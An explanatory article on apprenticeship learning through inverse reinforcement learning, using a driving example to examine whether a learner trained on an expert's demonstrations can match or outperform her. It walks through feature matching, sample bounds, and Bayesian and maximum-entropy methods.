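# Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning, and when the learner can outperform its expert with little exploration

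## What it means to learn a task from an expert's demonstrations

Apprenticeship learning is a family of machine-learning methods for learning a task from an expert's demonstrations, rather than from hand-written rules or a score that designers supply. One approach uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The system observes the expert, infers a reward function (a rule that scores situations as better or worse) that the expert seems to pursue, and then trains itself to collect as much of that reward as possible. Researchers developed this approach between 1998 and 2004, and driving was among its first examples.

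Suppose a good driver keeps a sensible distance and rarely changes lanes without reason, but sometimes brakes late or drifts toward the line while adjusting the radio. She is the expert, a term for whoever gives the demonstrations, skilled or not. The learner is the system trained on recordings of her driving. Could the learner come to drive better than she does, and could it do so without dangerous trials on the road? The answer depends on what "better" means and where the trials take place, though popular accounts tend to answer yes to both questions.

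### Driving as a sequence of decisions

Most work on these questions models the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). A state describes the situation at one moment, including the car's lane, its speed and the positions of the other cars. An action is something the driver can do, such as steering into the left lane. The dynamics are the probabilities that an action taken in one state will lead to each possible next state. For example, if the driver brakes on a wet road, the car will probably stop short of the truck ahead, but it might not. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there. The model also has a distribution over starting states and a reward function R, which gives each state a number.

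A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. The driver has one, though she could not write it down. Running a policy produces a stream of rewards, and their total, usually with later rewards discounted, is the return. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The discount factor determines how far ahead the driver is supposed to care. If she makes ten decisions a second and γ is 0.99, a reward one second ahead keeps about 90% of its value, a reward ten seconds ahead keeps 37%, and a reward a minute ahead keeps about 0.24%.

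Traffic is partly random, so a fair comparison of two policies uses their expected returns, meaning their average returns over many drives. A learner outperforms the expert if it has a higher expected return under the true reward, the unknown function that scores states by what the expert is trying to achieve. The comparison uses the true reward because a learner can easily do well on a reward that it inferred wrongly.

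A learner that has both the reward and the dynamics can compute a good policy without moving the car. If it lacks the dynamics, it must learn them, usually through exploration, which means taking actions to learn about the environment even though they may reduce reward or safety. For example, finding out how late a car can brake on ice requires braking too late at least once.

That leaves the reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a driver trades off many things at once, among them following distance, the curb, pedestrians, speed and the nuisance of changing lanes. They could list these things, and they could drive, but they did not believe they could write down the trade-offs as numbers. So they assume a reward of the form

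R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

Here φ(s) is a list of k features of the state, each a number between 0 and 1, and w is a list of weights, one for each feature. The designers choose the features, but the weights are unknown.

A designer can easily get the weights wrong when setting them by hand. Suppose there are only two features, "in a collision" and "off the road", and the designer gives them weights of −0.8 and −0.2, reasonably judging a collision to be four times as bad. A driver who swerves onto the shoulder for two seconds to avoid another car spends 20 steps there and loses 4 points (ignoring the discount). A driver who hits the car, in a collision that lasts one step, loses only 0.8, so the best policy under this reward is to crash.

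The method also assumes that the features cover everything the expert cares about. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator had fifteen features. Five indicated the car's lane, counting the two shoulders as lanes, and ten indicated the distance to the nearest car in that lane. If the expert also slows down near children, no choice of weights on these features can express that.

### Copying the actions

The most direct way to learn from the driver is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to fit a policy to the recordings, with each state as the input and the expert's action as the correct output. It does not use a reward. Dean Pomerleau used it in the late 1980s to train ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a real vehicle from coarse camera images.

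Cloning can fail because a driver's actions determine what she sees next. In the example in *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015), the cloned policy makes a small steering error and the car drifts from the middle of its lane. The view ahead now looks unlike most of the training images, so the next error is more likely, and it takes the car closer to the edge, where the expert hardly ever drove. A policy that errs with probability ε per decision on the expert's states would make about Tε mistakes over T decisions if its errors didn't affect what it saw later. In the worst case the number grows like T²ε, because a single early mistake can lead to mistakes at every later decision. For a two-minute drive with ten decisions a second and an error rate of one in 10,000, this raises the expected number of mistakes from 0.12 to roughly 70.

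Bagnell reports a test in a driving video game. The cloned policy predicted the human's steering well, even on images held back from training, and it still failed three or four times per lap. More data did not cure it. What did was a method called DAgger, in which the learner drives while the expert supplies the steering angle that she would have chosen, and the learner then trains on those corrections. With the same number of examples, failures fell to nearly zero per lap. Bagnell concludes that nobody learns to drive just by watching. (On a real road, of course, DAgger puts a half-trained policy in charge of the car.)

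Highway data show a similar pattern. Kuefler and colleagues note in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) that cloned driving models stay accurate for a few seconds at most when the task allows the car to leave its lane, and that their errors can lead to off-road driving and collisions.

Less of this problem is inherent in copying than people used to think, at least when the actions are discrete. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) trace part of it to how the policy is fitted. With quadratic growth, a drive twice as long needs four times as many demonstrations to keep the total shortfall the same. It needs only twice as many if the training penalises the policy based on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action, instead of counting mismatches. This result holds when the expert always does the same thing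 in the same state and the learner's class of policies contains the expert's. For an expert whose actions vary at random, such as a driver with slips, they prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general.

The problem can be worse when actions are continuous, as in steering. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where small disturbances die out by themselves. Their main result applies to learners that do not know the dynamics and use smooth, deterministic policies. More complicated policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this exponential growth, as can demonstrations that are spread widely enough around the usual path. In robotics, the recent survey *Physical AI* (2026) still lists unseen states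 that arise from the policy's own errors as a limitation of all variants of behaviour cloning.

Even without drift, cloning has the wrong objective if the learner is meant to outperform the expert, because it trains the learner to act as she does, including braking late. Copying only her most common action in each state can remove some of her random mistakes, but the learner will still pick up her bad habits.

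### Inferring what the actions were for

IRL instead uses the same recordings to determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, first posed this problem, in which the learner has a model of the agent's environment and measurements of the agent's behaviour and sensory inputs. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms and suggested apprenticeship learning as one use for them.

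Their version assumes optimal behaviour, and the driver with slips is not optimal. Abbeel and Ng relaxed this assumption in 2004, requiring only that the expert is trying to maximise some reward, "without necessarily succeeding". This makes it sensible to ask whether a learner can outperform her, since nobody can outperform an optimal expert.

Abbeel and Ng infer a reward because they consider it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", compared with a policy or a table of how good each state is. It is succinct because fifteen weights can replace a rule that covers every arrangement of traffic. It should transfer because the goal often stays the same when the right actions change. A driver who switches from a small car to a loaded truck has to brake much earlier, so her old actions are a poor guide, but she still wants to avoid collisions and stay on the road.

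Abbeel and Ng present this as a presupposition of reinforcement learning, the field that trains policies on a given reward, and not as something they have demonstrated. Arora and Doshi also qualify it in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They say that another agent can use an inferred reward as it stands if it shares the expert's environment and goals, and that the reward is still a useful starting point if these differ slightly. All of this assumes that the learner has inferred the right reward, but many different rewards can explain the same driving.

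A reward helps with drift only if the learner knows what its actions will lead to. Rajaraman and colleagues observe in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) that in a state absent from its data, a learner knows neither what the expert would do there nor what each action would lead to. A reward helps with the first problem, because the learner can work out for itself that it should get back on the road, but it doesn't help with the second.

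An experiment in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) shows the benefit of IRL when the learner has access to the dynamics. The task was to descend a tree of choices. The expert did it perfectly, but the learner's chosen action was replaced by a random one 20% of the time. One action led back up the tree, so recovery was possible. The cloned policy could not recover once it had left the expert's path, while an IRL method that took account of the dynamics returned to the path and earned higher returns. Without the dynamics, the advantage is much less clear. The exponential lower bound that Simchowitz and colleagues prove also applies to IRL if the learner has only recorded demonstrations and ends up with the same simple kind of policy.

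### Three claims in one

Jordan Alexander, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer, gives the popular version of the claim: from an approximately optimal expert, apprenticeship learning produces a policy with comparable or better performance, "using minimal exploration". When people say this about a learner that uses IRL, they are really making three claims:

- The learner can recover the true reward from the demonstrations.
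- By optimising the reward it has inferred, the learner can outperform the expert.
- The learner needs little exploration to do this.

Each of these could be true while the others are false, and the founding papers support some much better than others. Alexander credits all of them to the 2004 paper, but in that paper the dynamics are known and the reward is unknown. It guarantees a return close to the expert's, and Abbeel and Ng say their algorithm may never recover her reward. The steps Alexander goes on to describe come from Abbeel and Ng's 2005 paper, *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*. There the reward is known and the dynamics are unknown, and they show that after some demonstrations the learner needs no explicit exploration. Neither theorem covers a learner that has only recordings of the driver, because it knows neither the reward nor the dynamics.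 Both papers use the phrase "or better", but the theorems guarantee only that the learner's return will be at most slightly below the expert's.

That floor refers to the expert's average. Say the driver makes the same trip ten times, and by the true reward nine trips score 90 and the one with a slip scores 40. Her average is 85. A learner that scores 88 every time has outperformed her only by avoiding the slip, and it has never driven as well as she usually does. Beating her best demonstration is a much stronger achievement, because the learner has to do something she never showed it. The best demonstration is also an unreliable benchmark, since the traffic may just have been light that day. Someone who hears that a learner "surpasses the expert" could easily think it beat her best demonstration when the evidence shows only that it beat her average.

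### Where the exploring happens

"Little exploration" is ambiguous as well, since a learner can try things out on the real system, in a simulator, or not at all.

Mistakes on a real road have real consequences, so it matters whether the learner takes odd actions to gather information or just runs the policy that looks best under its current model, called an exploitation policy. The 2005 result removes the need for the odd actions, but the learner still runs policies that may turn out worse than the expert's and learns from how they fail.

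A crash in a simulator uses only a little computing time, so a learner can explore extensively, even crashing a million times on its way to a good policy, without putting anyone at risk. The 2004 driving experiments worked this way, on a simulated highway. But a simulator is a model of the dynamics, and someone has to build it, often from data collected on the real system. When a controller works in simulation and then fails in reality, engineers commonly adjust the simulator until it predicts the failure, as Abbeel and Ng describe in their 2005 paper, so some of the trial and error still happens on the real system.

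A learner can also train on recorded data alone, with no further access to the road, a simulator or the expert. Behaviour cloning and some forms of IRL work this way. Training is safe because the policy doesn't control a car, but the effects of its mistakes first appear when it is put to use in one.

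## How the learner matches the expert by matching features

The learner in Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm has a model of the dynamics, a list of features, and a planner, meaning any reinforcement-learning method that computes the best policy for a given reward. It lacks only the weights w, but it doesn't need to find the right ones. It looks for a policy whose driving produces the same total as the expert's for each feature.

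### What has to match

These totals are the policy's feature expectations. For each feature, take its value at every step of a drive, discount it, add up the results, and average over many drives:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a car that always keeps to the right lane has a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for the feature "in the right lane" and 0 for every other lane. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, so the expected return is the same weighted sum of these totals, w·μ(π), where μ(π) is the policy's feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected return, whatever the weights are.

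The algorithm estimates the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging her discounted feature totals over m recorded drives. It uses only the states she passed through, not her steering, so unlike a cloned policy, the learner can reach the same totals by different actions.

The totals don't have to match exactly. Suppose the learner has a policy π whose totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, in the ordinary Euclidean sense. Call a list of weights admissible if their absolute values add up to at most 1. (This keeps the reward at each step between −1 and 1. It loses nothing, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are best.) Then for every admissible w,

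|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1 · ε.

The left side is the difference between the learner's return and the expert's. The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because the length of w is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Abbeel and Ng assume that the true weights are admissible, so the learner's true return is within ε of the expert's even though the true weights are unknown.

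### Finding such a policy

Nobody can check all the policies one by one, since even a small task has an astronomical number of them. The algorithm instead builds up a short list:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, have the planner compute the best policy under those weights, add it to the list with its feature expectations, and go back to step 2.

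Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning, a guess at a reward that would explain why the expert drives the way she does and not like any of the learner's attempts so far. The algorithm chooses w, with length at most 1, to maximise the smallest value of w·(μ_E − μ⁽ʲ⁾), where μ⁽ʲ⁾ belongs to the j-th policy on the list. This max-margin version needs a solver for quadratic programs. A support vector machine solves the same problem to find the widest gap between two classes of points. Here one class is the expert's single point and the other is the learner's attempts.

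The projection version doesn't need the solver. It keeps a single point μ̄, which starts at the feature expectations of the first policy. In each iteration, it sets the weights to the vector from μ̄ to the expert's feature expectations, w = μ_E − μ̄, and the planner returns the best policy for those weights. The algorithm then moves μ̄ to the point nearest μ_E on the line from μ̄ to the new policy's feature expectations. It stops when the length of w is at most ε.

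The running point gets closer to μ_E every time. The planner could have returned the expert's own driving policy, so the policy it does return must score at least as well under w. That policy's point therefore lies at least as far in the direction of the arrow as the expert's does, and the line from the old running point towards it must pass nearer to μ_E than the old running point was.

A point on the line between two policies represents a mixture of them. The learner flips a weighted coin at the start of each drive and follows the chosen policy to the end, so over many drives its feature totals average out according to the coin's weights. A learner that mixes a reckless policy with a timid one has moderate averages, even though each drive is either reckless or timid. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, cite a way to turn the mixture into one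 policy that randomises at each step and has the same feature expectations. In each state, this policy picks each action with probability proportional to how often the mixture takes it there, with later visits discounted.

The same paper identifies the projection version as an optimisation method that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956, so improvements to that method can be used here. One is "away steps", which remove weight from poor early policies in the mixture instead of always adding new ones. With away steps, halving ε adds a roughly fixed number of rounds, whereas under the 2004 bound it roughly quadruples the number of rounds.

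*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) extends the correspondence to the max-margin version, which matches a variant of Frank–Wolfe with a better theoretical rate of convergence. Abbeel and Ng reported in 2004 that the max-margin and projection versions converged at similar speeds over 30 rounds, with the projection version slightly ahead. The 2021 paper nevertheless says that their experiments showed the max-margin version's advantage.

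### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after at most

O( k / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1−γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where k is the number of features. For 15 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the expression in their proof comes to about 11,000 rounds, each with a full planning problem to solve. They ran their driving experiment for 30.

Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, prove convergence even when the planner's policy falls short of the best one by up to ε_RL. But their bound on the number of rounds has ε² − ε_RL in the denominator, where ε is the allowed gap between learner and expert, so matching the expert within 0.1 requires a planner error below 0.01.

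All this takes μ_E as known, and the learner has only an estimate of it. Abbeel and Ng split the tolerance in two, with half for the estimate and half for the algorithm's own stopping rule. To keep the whole list of k totals within ε/2, it is enough to get each one right to within ε/(2√k). Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of m independent samples is likely to stray from the truth, then gives the number of demonstrations that suffices for the guarantee to hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

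m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ).

With k = 15, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is 3,000 × log 600, or about 19,200 demonstrations. Each would need only five seconds of driving, because at ten decisions a second, a reward five seconds ahead keeps just half a percent of its value. The total would be about 27 hours. The driving experiment used a single two-minute demonstration.

The guarantee is also weak at ε = 1. Although this is only 5% of the range of returns here, which runs from −10 to 10, a learner could spend about 9% of its time in collisions, against none for the expert, and still be within a distance of 1 of her.

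Later work suggests that the bound is loose. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, remove the factor k for their own algorithm and believe that the same analysis covers the projection version. The example would still require more than 11,000 demonstrations. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the sharper bound to policies that the projection version had learned on small grids, with γ = 0.9. With one demonstration, it limited the learner's shortfall to about 143, which is uninformative because no two policies in that setting can differ by more than 20. The sharper bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94, while Brown and Niekum's own method reached 0.94 with one.

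Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) did a similar calculation with the 2004 bound itself in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They measured the shortfall from the best policy as a fraction of the gap between the best policy and a random one. Under this bound, a shortfall of at most 0.5 required 64,963 demonstrations on their grids, and a shortfall of at most 0.1 required 1,624,056.

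These comparisons are a little unfair to the older bounds, which hold for every admissible reward and however the expert chooses her actions. Both newer methods assume that she is more likely to choose better actions, according to a particular model, and then concentrate on the rewards that make her recorded actions probable. If the model is wrong, the tighter figure may be wrong too. Still, a bound of this size is little help in judging whether two minutes of driving are enough, and the only evidence on that question is experimental.

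### A better policy that the algorithm never finds

The learner can also match the expert exactly and still miss an obviously better policy. Suppose there are two features, keeping up speed and giving a smooth ride, and three policies. Policy A is fast and jerky, with feature expectations (1, 0). Policy B is slow and smooth, with (0, 1). Policy C does well on both, with (0.8, 0.8). The expert is fast on some days and smooth on others, which gives it feature expectations of (0.5, 0.5).

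Start the projection version from A. The arrow to the expert is (0.5, 0.5) − (1, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5), so the first guess at the reward penalises speed and favours smoothness. Under these weights A scores −0.5, C scores 0 and B scores 0.5. The planner returns B. The point nearest to the expert on the line from A to B is the halfway point, (0.5, 0.5), which is exactly where she is. The distance is zero and the algorithm stops. The learner will flip a fair coin before each drive and follow A or B, and it has never come across C. (The max-margin version does the same.)

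Starting from C doesn't help, because C has more speed and smoothness than the expert does. The first weights would then be (−0.3, −0.3), which penalise both features, so the algorithm would train back down to her level. Even with all three policies on the list, the only mixture that exactly matches (0.5, 0.5) is half A, half B and no C.

This looks perverse only because the names of the features tell the reader that more is better. The learner doesn't know that. The table shows the returns under four admissible rewards:

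| True weights | A | B | C | Expert | Half A, half B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the last row, where both features are bad, C is the worst policy of the lot. The mixture equals the expert in every row, and that is what the guarantee promises. It also means that the guarantee has to cut both ways. If a policy beat the expert by more than ε under some weights, it would fall short of her by more than ε once all the signs were reversed, and the reversed weights are admissible too. Syed and Schapire point out that the learner is therefore certain to do almost as well as the expert but also "almost as badly". (Their remedy is to tell the learner in advance which features are good.)

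Another test used a simulated highway, where one expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The expert averaged 2.23 collisions and 8.0 off-road events per second, and the policy learned by the projection version of the algorithm had the same averages. A second expert drove fast and ignored collisions, averaging 1.1 per second. The learner matched that rate too, and in both cases the algorithm was working correctly.

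The example also shows why the weights are a poor guide to the true reward. The algorithm computed only one set of weights, (−0.5, 0.5), and if the expert values speed and smoothness equally, the weight on speed has the wrong sign. In the projection version, the weights are the difference between the expert's totals and the learner's current ones, so they describe what the learner still has too much or too little of. As the match improves, the weights shrink towards zero, and a reward of zero is consistent with any behaviour.

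### Where "or better" comes from

Abbeel and Ng's phrase "comparable to or better than" has still persisted. Ambainis and Lim derive the two-sided bound, but write in the same paper that algorithms in this framework do "as well as, or better than" the expert.

The phrase is fair in one sense. The max-margin version ends with a list of policies, which can be mixed or given to a person to try and choose from. When the algorithm stops, the list contains, for every admissible w, at least one policy whose return is no more than ε below the expert's and may be far above it. In the example, the list is A and B. If only speed counts, A's return is 1 and the expert's is 0.5, so a person who picks A gets a learner with twice the expert's return. By Carathéodory's theorem, a result in geometry, the list can be reduced to at most k + 1 policies, which is 16 for the driving task.

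But the person has to recognise that A is better. This takes knowledge of the true reward that the learner never got from the demonstrations, so the improvement still comes from the person. Recognising the better policy is much easier than writing the reward down, since people can often tell good driving from bad when they see it. Also, C, which anyone who likes both speed and smoothness would pick, is on the list only if the algorithm happened to start there.

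### The grid and the highway

Abbeel and Ng's first experiments used a grid of 128 by 128 cells. They divided it into 64 square regions, with one feature for each, and gave about a tenth of the regions a positive reward of random size. The learner could move in four directions, but 30% of its moves failed and sent it in a random direction. The expert followed the optimal policy, so no learner could outperform it.

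"Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning" compared the algorithm with three ways of copying the expert. The first repeated the expert's action in any cell where the learner had seen the expert before, and acted at random elsewhere. The second chose actions in each region as often as the expert had chosen them there, and the third always took the expert's most common action in the region. The algorithm came close to the expert's return after only a few demonstrations. The first copying method needed far more, and the two region-based methods never reached that level because one rule per region is too crude for the task.

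That is far from the theoretical bound, which gives about 100,000 demonstrations for 64 features and a tolerance of 5% of the range of returns. But the comparison favoured the algorithm in two ways. The algorithm was given the dynamics and could plan a route through any of the 16,384 cells, while the copying methods had no data for places the expert hadn't visited. Abbeel and Ng also scored it by the best policy on its list, which they could identify because they knew the true reward. A user who didn't know the reward would have to choose well from the list or settle for the mixture.

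The driving experiment is closer to the case of the human driver. The simulated car travels at 25 metres per second (56 mph), faster than all the other traffic, and can't slow down. It can only steer between three lanes and the two shoulders, so leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. One author demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The "nice" driver avoids collisions above all and prefers lanes further to the right. The "nasty" driver hits as many cars as possible. A third driver leaves the right lane for its shoulder to avoid cars, while a fourth returns from the shoulder to the lane to hit them. The last driver stays in the middle lane and ignores all other cars. For each style, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds and a person picked a policy from the results.

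Abbeel and Ng give figures for 6 of the 15 features, and these work out as shares of driving time. For collisions they are:

| Style | Expert's time in collision | Learner's time in collision | Weight on collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, nice | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Right lane, nasty | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

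The learner picked up every driving style, including the nasty one. The nasty expert spent 14 seconds of the two minutes in contact with other cars, and the learner spent slightly longer. The learner's only standard for good driving comes from the demonstrations, whereas a method that inferred what good driving is would have driven differently.

The lanes match less closely than the collisions. The nasty expert split her time almost evenly between the middle lane (46.7%) and the right lane (47.0%), while the learner spent 32.0% of its time in the middle lane and 57.6% in the right. On the scale of the earlier example, with γ = 0.9, this is a distance of nearly 1.9, well above a tolerance of 1. The person chose a single policy that looked right, and a single policy can be further from the expert than the best mixture is.

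The weights mostly make sense, as Abbeel and Ng remark, though they repeat that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. Collisions have a negative weight for both nice drivers, a positive weight for both nasty drivers and a weight near zero for the driver who ignores traffic. Other weights are harder to interpret. The nasty driver on the right spends 71% of her time on the shoulder, yet the shoulder's weight (0.056) is slightly lower than the right lane's (0.059). Presumably the features for the distance to other cars, most of which are missing from the published figures, explain why she spends so much time there.

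Abbeel and Ng couldn't report returns because nobody specified a true reward for any of these styles. The experiment is good evidence that the method can imitate a style from two minutes of data, but it can't show that a learner outperformed its expert.

Brown and Niekum found that comparing drivers by feature totals can mislead when the match is only rough. They recorded one short demonstration of safe driving, in which the car changed lanes at random but never hit anything. They then ranked three other drivers by the largest gap between any of their feature totals and the demonstration's, with the smallest gap first. A driver who ignored other cars and averaged 13.65 collisions ranked first, one who aimed at other cars and averaged 42.75 ranked second, and one who never crashed but preferred the right lane ranked last. A car is always in some lane but only occasionally in a crash, so differences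 in lane choice outweighed differences in collisions. An exact match would rule out the two dangerous drivers, but a loose one might not, and the learner can't tell from the totals alone that avoiding crashes matters more than lane choice.

### Mimicry by way of a reward

In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay from a blog on controlling AI systems, Paul Christiano argues that the method is best understood as imitation. He reads step 2 as training a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from all of the learner's attempts. The planner then searches for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert's, and the two steps repeat until no linear rule can separate the learner from the expert. He considers both "reward function" and "classifier" reasonable names for w, but prefers "classifier" because it has fewer connotations. He concludes that the learner will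 never outperform the expert and will reproduce "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstrations.

The learner matches the expert's feature totals only to within a tolerance ε, and a user who picks a single policy from the algorithm's list may get a looser match. The matching also covers only what can be measured as a weighted sum of the features. An expert driver might, for example, brake late and drift within her lane while adjusting the radio. If one of the features records a very short gap to the car ahead, her late braking affects her totals, and the learner will aim for the same amount of it. None of Abbeel and Ng's fifteen features measures drifting within a lane, so the learner has no reason to copy or avoid it.

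Christiano worries mainly about a learner that can't do everything the expert does. Suppose a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, but the learner can't. The classifier may learn the rule that whoever collects a star is human. The learner then keeps trying to collect stars and scores very few points, even if it could have matched the person's score by other means. The 2004 proofs exclude this case by assuming that some policy available to the learner has the expert's feature expectations and that the planner can find the best policy for any weights. The first assumption fails when a robot has a weaker arm than its expert.

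He suggests that the expert should adapt her demonstrations to the learner. She sees that the rule depends on stars and gives new demonstrations in which she plays for points and leaves the stars alone. With a linear rule, she might see this dependence from the weights. It would be much harder to see if she moved through the game in an entirely different way from the learner.

Many researchers concerned with AI safety had dismissed mimicry because it seemed unable to exceed human level. Christiano doubts this limit, since an expert who uses AI systems herself can demonstrate far more than an unaided person can, but he calls it a big open question whether the approach can make full use of AI's abilities. He considers it a more serious problem that imitating someone is often harder than achieving the same goal another way. Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* says that a system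 that fails to imitate is unlikely to pursue a hostile goal, and that the difficulty is getting the best possible performance from it as its abilities grow.

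## Why optimising the inferred reward can beat the expert

A learner that matches the expert's feature totals only matches her return. To outperform her, it has to look for the policy that maximises the inferred reward.

As Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) put it in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, a learner that can work out what a poor expert intended ought in principle to be able to exceed her performance. The argument has three premises:

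- The expert pursues some reward but executes it imperfectly.
- The learner can tell her errors apart from her aims.
- The learner optimises the reward better than she acts on it.

Drivers make mistakes, and a computer with a good model of the dynamics could plausibly optimise better than a person, since it doesn't get tired or distracted. The main difficulty is telling a driver's errors from their aims, because the recordings contain only what the driver did. Late braking might be a slip, a bad habit or a preference for brisk driving, and it can look the same in all three cases. The learner therefore needs an assumption about what errors look like. The usual assumption is that errors are random, and that the expert makes an error less often the more reward it loses.

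### A model of an expert who slips

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir made this assumption in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their model, the probability that the expert takes action a in state s is proportional to

exp(α Q*(s, a)).

Here Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and α is the learner's confidence in the expert. If α is 0, the expert picks actions at random. If α is very large, the expert almost always picks the best one. For values in between, the odds of the expert picking one action over another grow exponentially with the difference in their Q* values. With α = 1 and two actions, the expert picks the better one 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more than the other, 88% if it is worth 2 more and 99.3% if it is worth 5 more.

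The learner then uses this model to infer the reward from the recorded actions. It starts with a prior probability for each possible reward and multiplies it by the probability of the recorded actions under that reward. Under the noisy model, if the expert brakes late once, the rewards under which braking late is a mistake become only somewhat less likely, and hundreds of times when the expert brakes on time can outweigh it. If the learner assumed a perfect expert, braking late once would rule out all of those rewards, including the true one.

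This gives a probability distribution over rewards, but the learner needs one policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for the average reward has the smallest expected shortfall, because a policy's return is linear in the reward. Its average return over the candidate rewards therefore equals its return under the average reward. Suppose the learner thinks there is an 80% chance that keeping a long gap to the car ahead is worth 1 more than closing up, and a 20% chance that it is worth 3 less. On average it is worth 0.2 more, so the learner keeps the long gap every time, without the noise that the model assumes in the expert's choices.

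The guarantee holds on average over the learner's own beliefs, so it is only as reliable as the prior and the noise model. In experiments on randomly generated tasks with good but imperfect experts, this method's policies came closer to optimal than those from Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm. That comparison doesn't show whether the method's policies beat the experts.

The model also assumes that the expert's policy stays the same throughout the recordings, which isn't true of a new driver who improves from week to week. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies such experts. It proves guarantees for some ways of inferring the reward and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

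*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses a closely related model that assigns probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(θ·f), where f lists the path's feature totals and θ the reward weights. Of all the distributions over paths that match the expert's feature totals, this one has the highest entropy (it is the most random). Any other matching distribution would favour some paths over others for reasons that the features don't support.

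The two models can assign different probabilities to the same route. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. In the action-based model, the driver is equally likely to take either road at each junction, so the route that branches off alone gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. In the path-based model, each route gets a third.

Maximum entropy IRL maximises the randomness of whole paths, which causes a problem when outcomes are uncertain, as they are in traffic. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes, because those actions make the path more random. The causal version, which they call the most popular form of IRL, counts only the randomness in the expert's choices.

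Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a route chosen by expected travel time alone. This is good evidence that the model can predict drivers, but no evidence that a learner can outperform them, because a learner that found better routes would score worse on this test.

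### Dropping the noise

Fitting the maximum entropy model means choosing the weights that make the recorded paths as probable as possible. The objective's slope with respect to each weight is the expert's total for the corresponding feature minus the model's, so the totals match at the best fit. Ziebart and colleagues point out that a learner following the fitted model therefore does only as well as the expert, and makes mistakes because the model includes them.

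The learner can improve on this by keeping the fitted reward and dropping the noise. Gleave and Toyer show that the fitted random policy comes from the same calculation as ordinary planning, except that a "soft" maximum over actions (the logarithm of a sum of exponentials) replaces the hard one. Restoring the hard maximum gives a policy that always takes the best action under the fitted reward. Measured by that reward, this policy does at least as well as the fitted random policy, and therefore at least as well as the expert. Whether the improvement carries over to the true reward depends on how well the two rewards agree.

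The fitted policy maximises its return plus its entropy, and entropy cannot be negative. This also limits the improvement: under the fitted reward, the best policy's return can exceed the fitted policy's by at most the fitted policy's entropy. The learner therefore has little to gain if the model can explain the expert's driving with almost no randomness.

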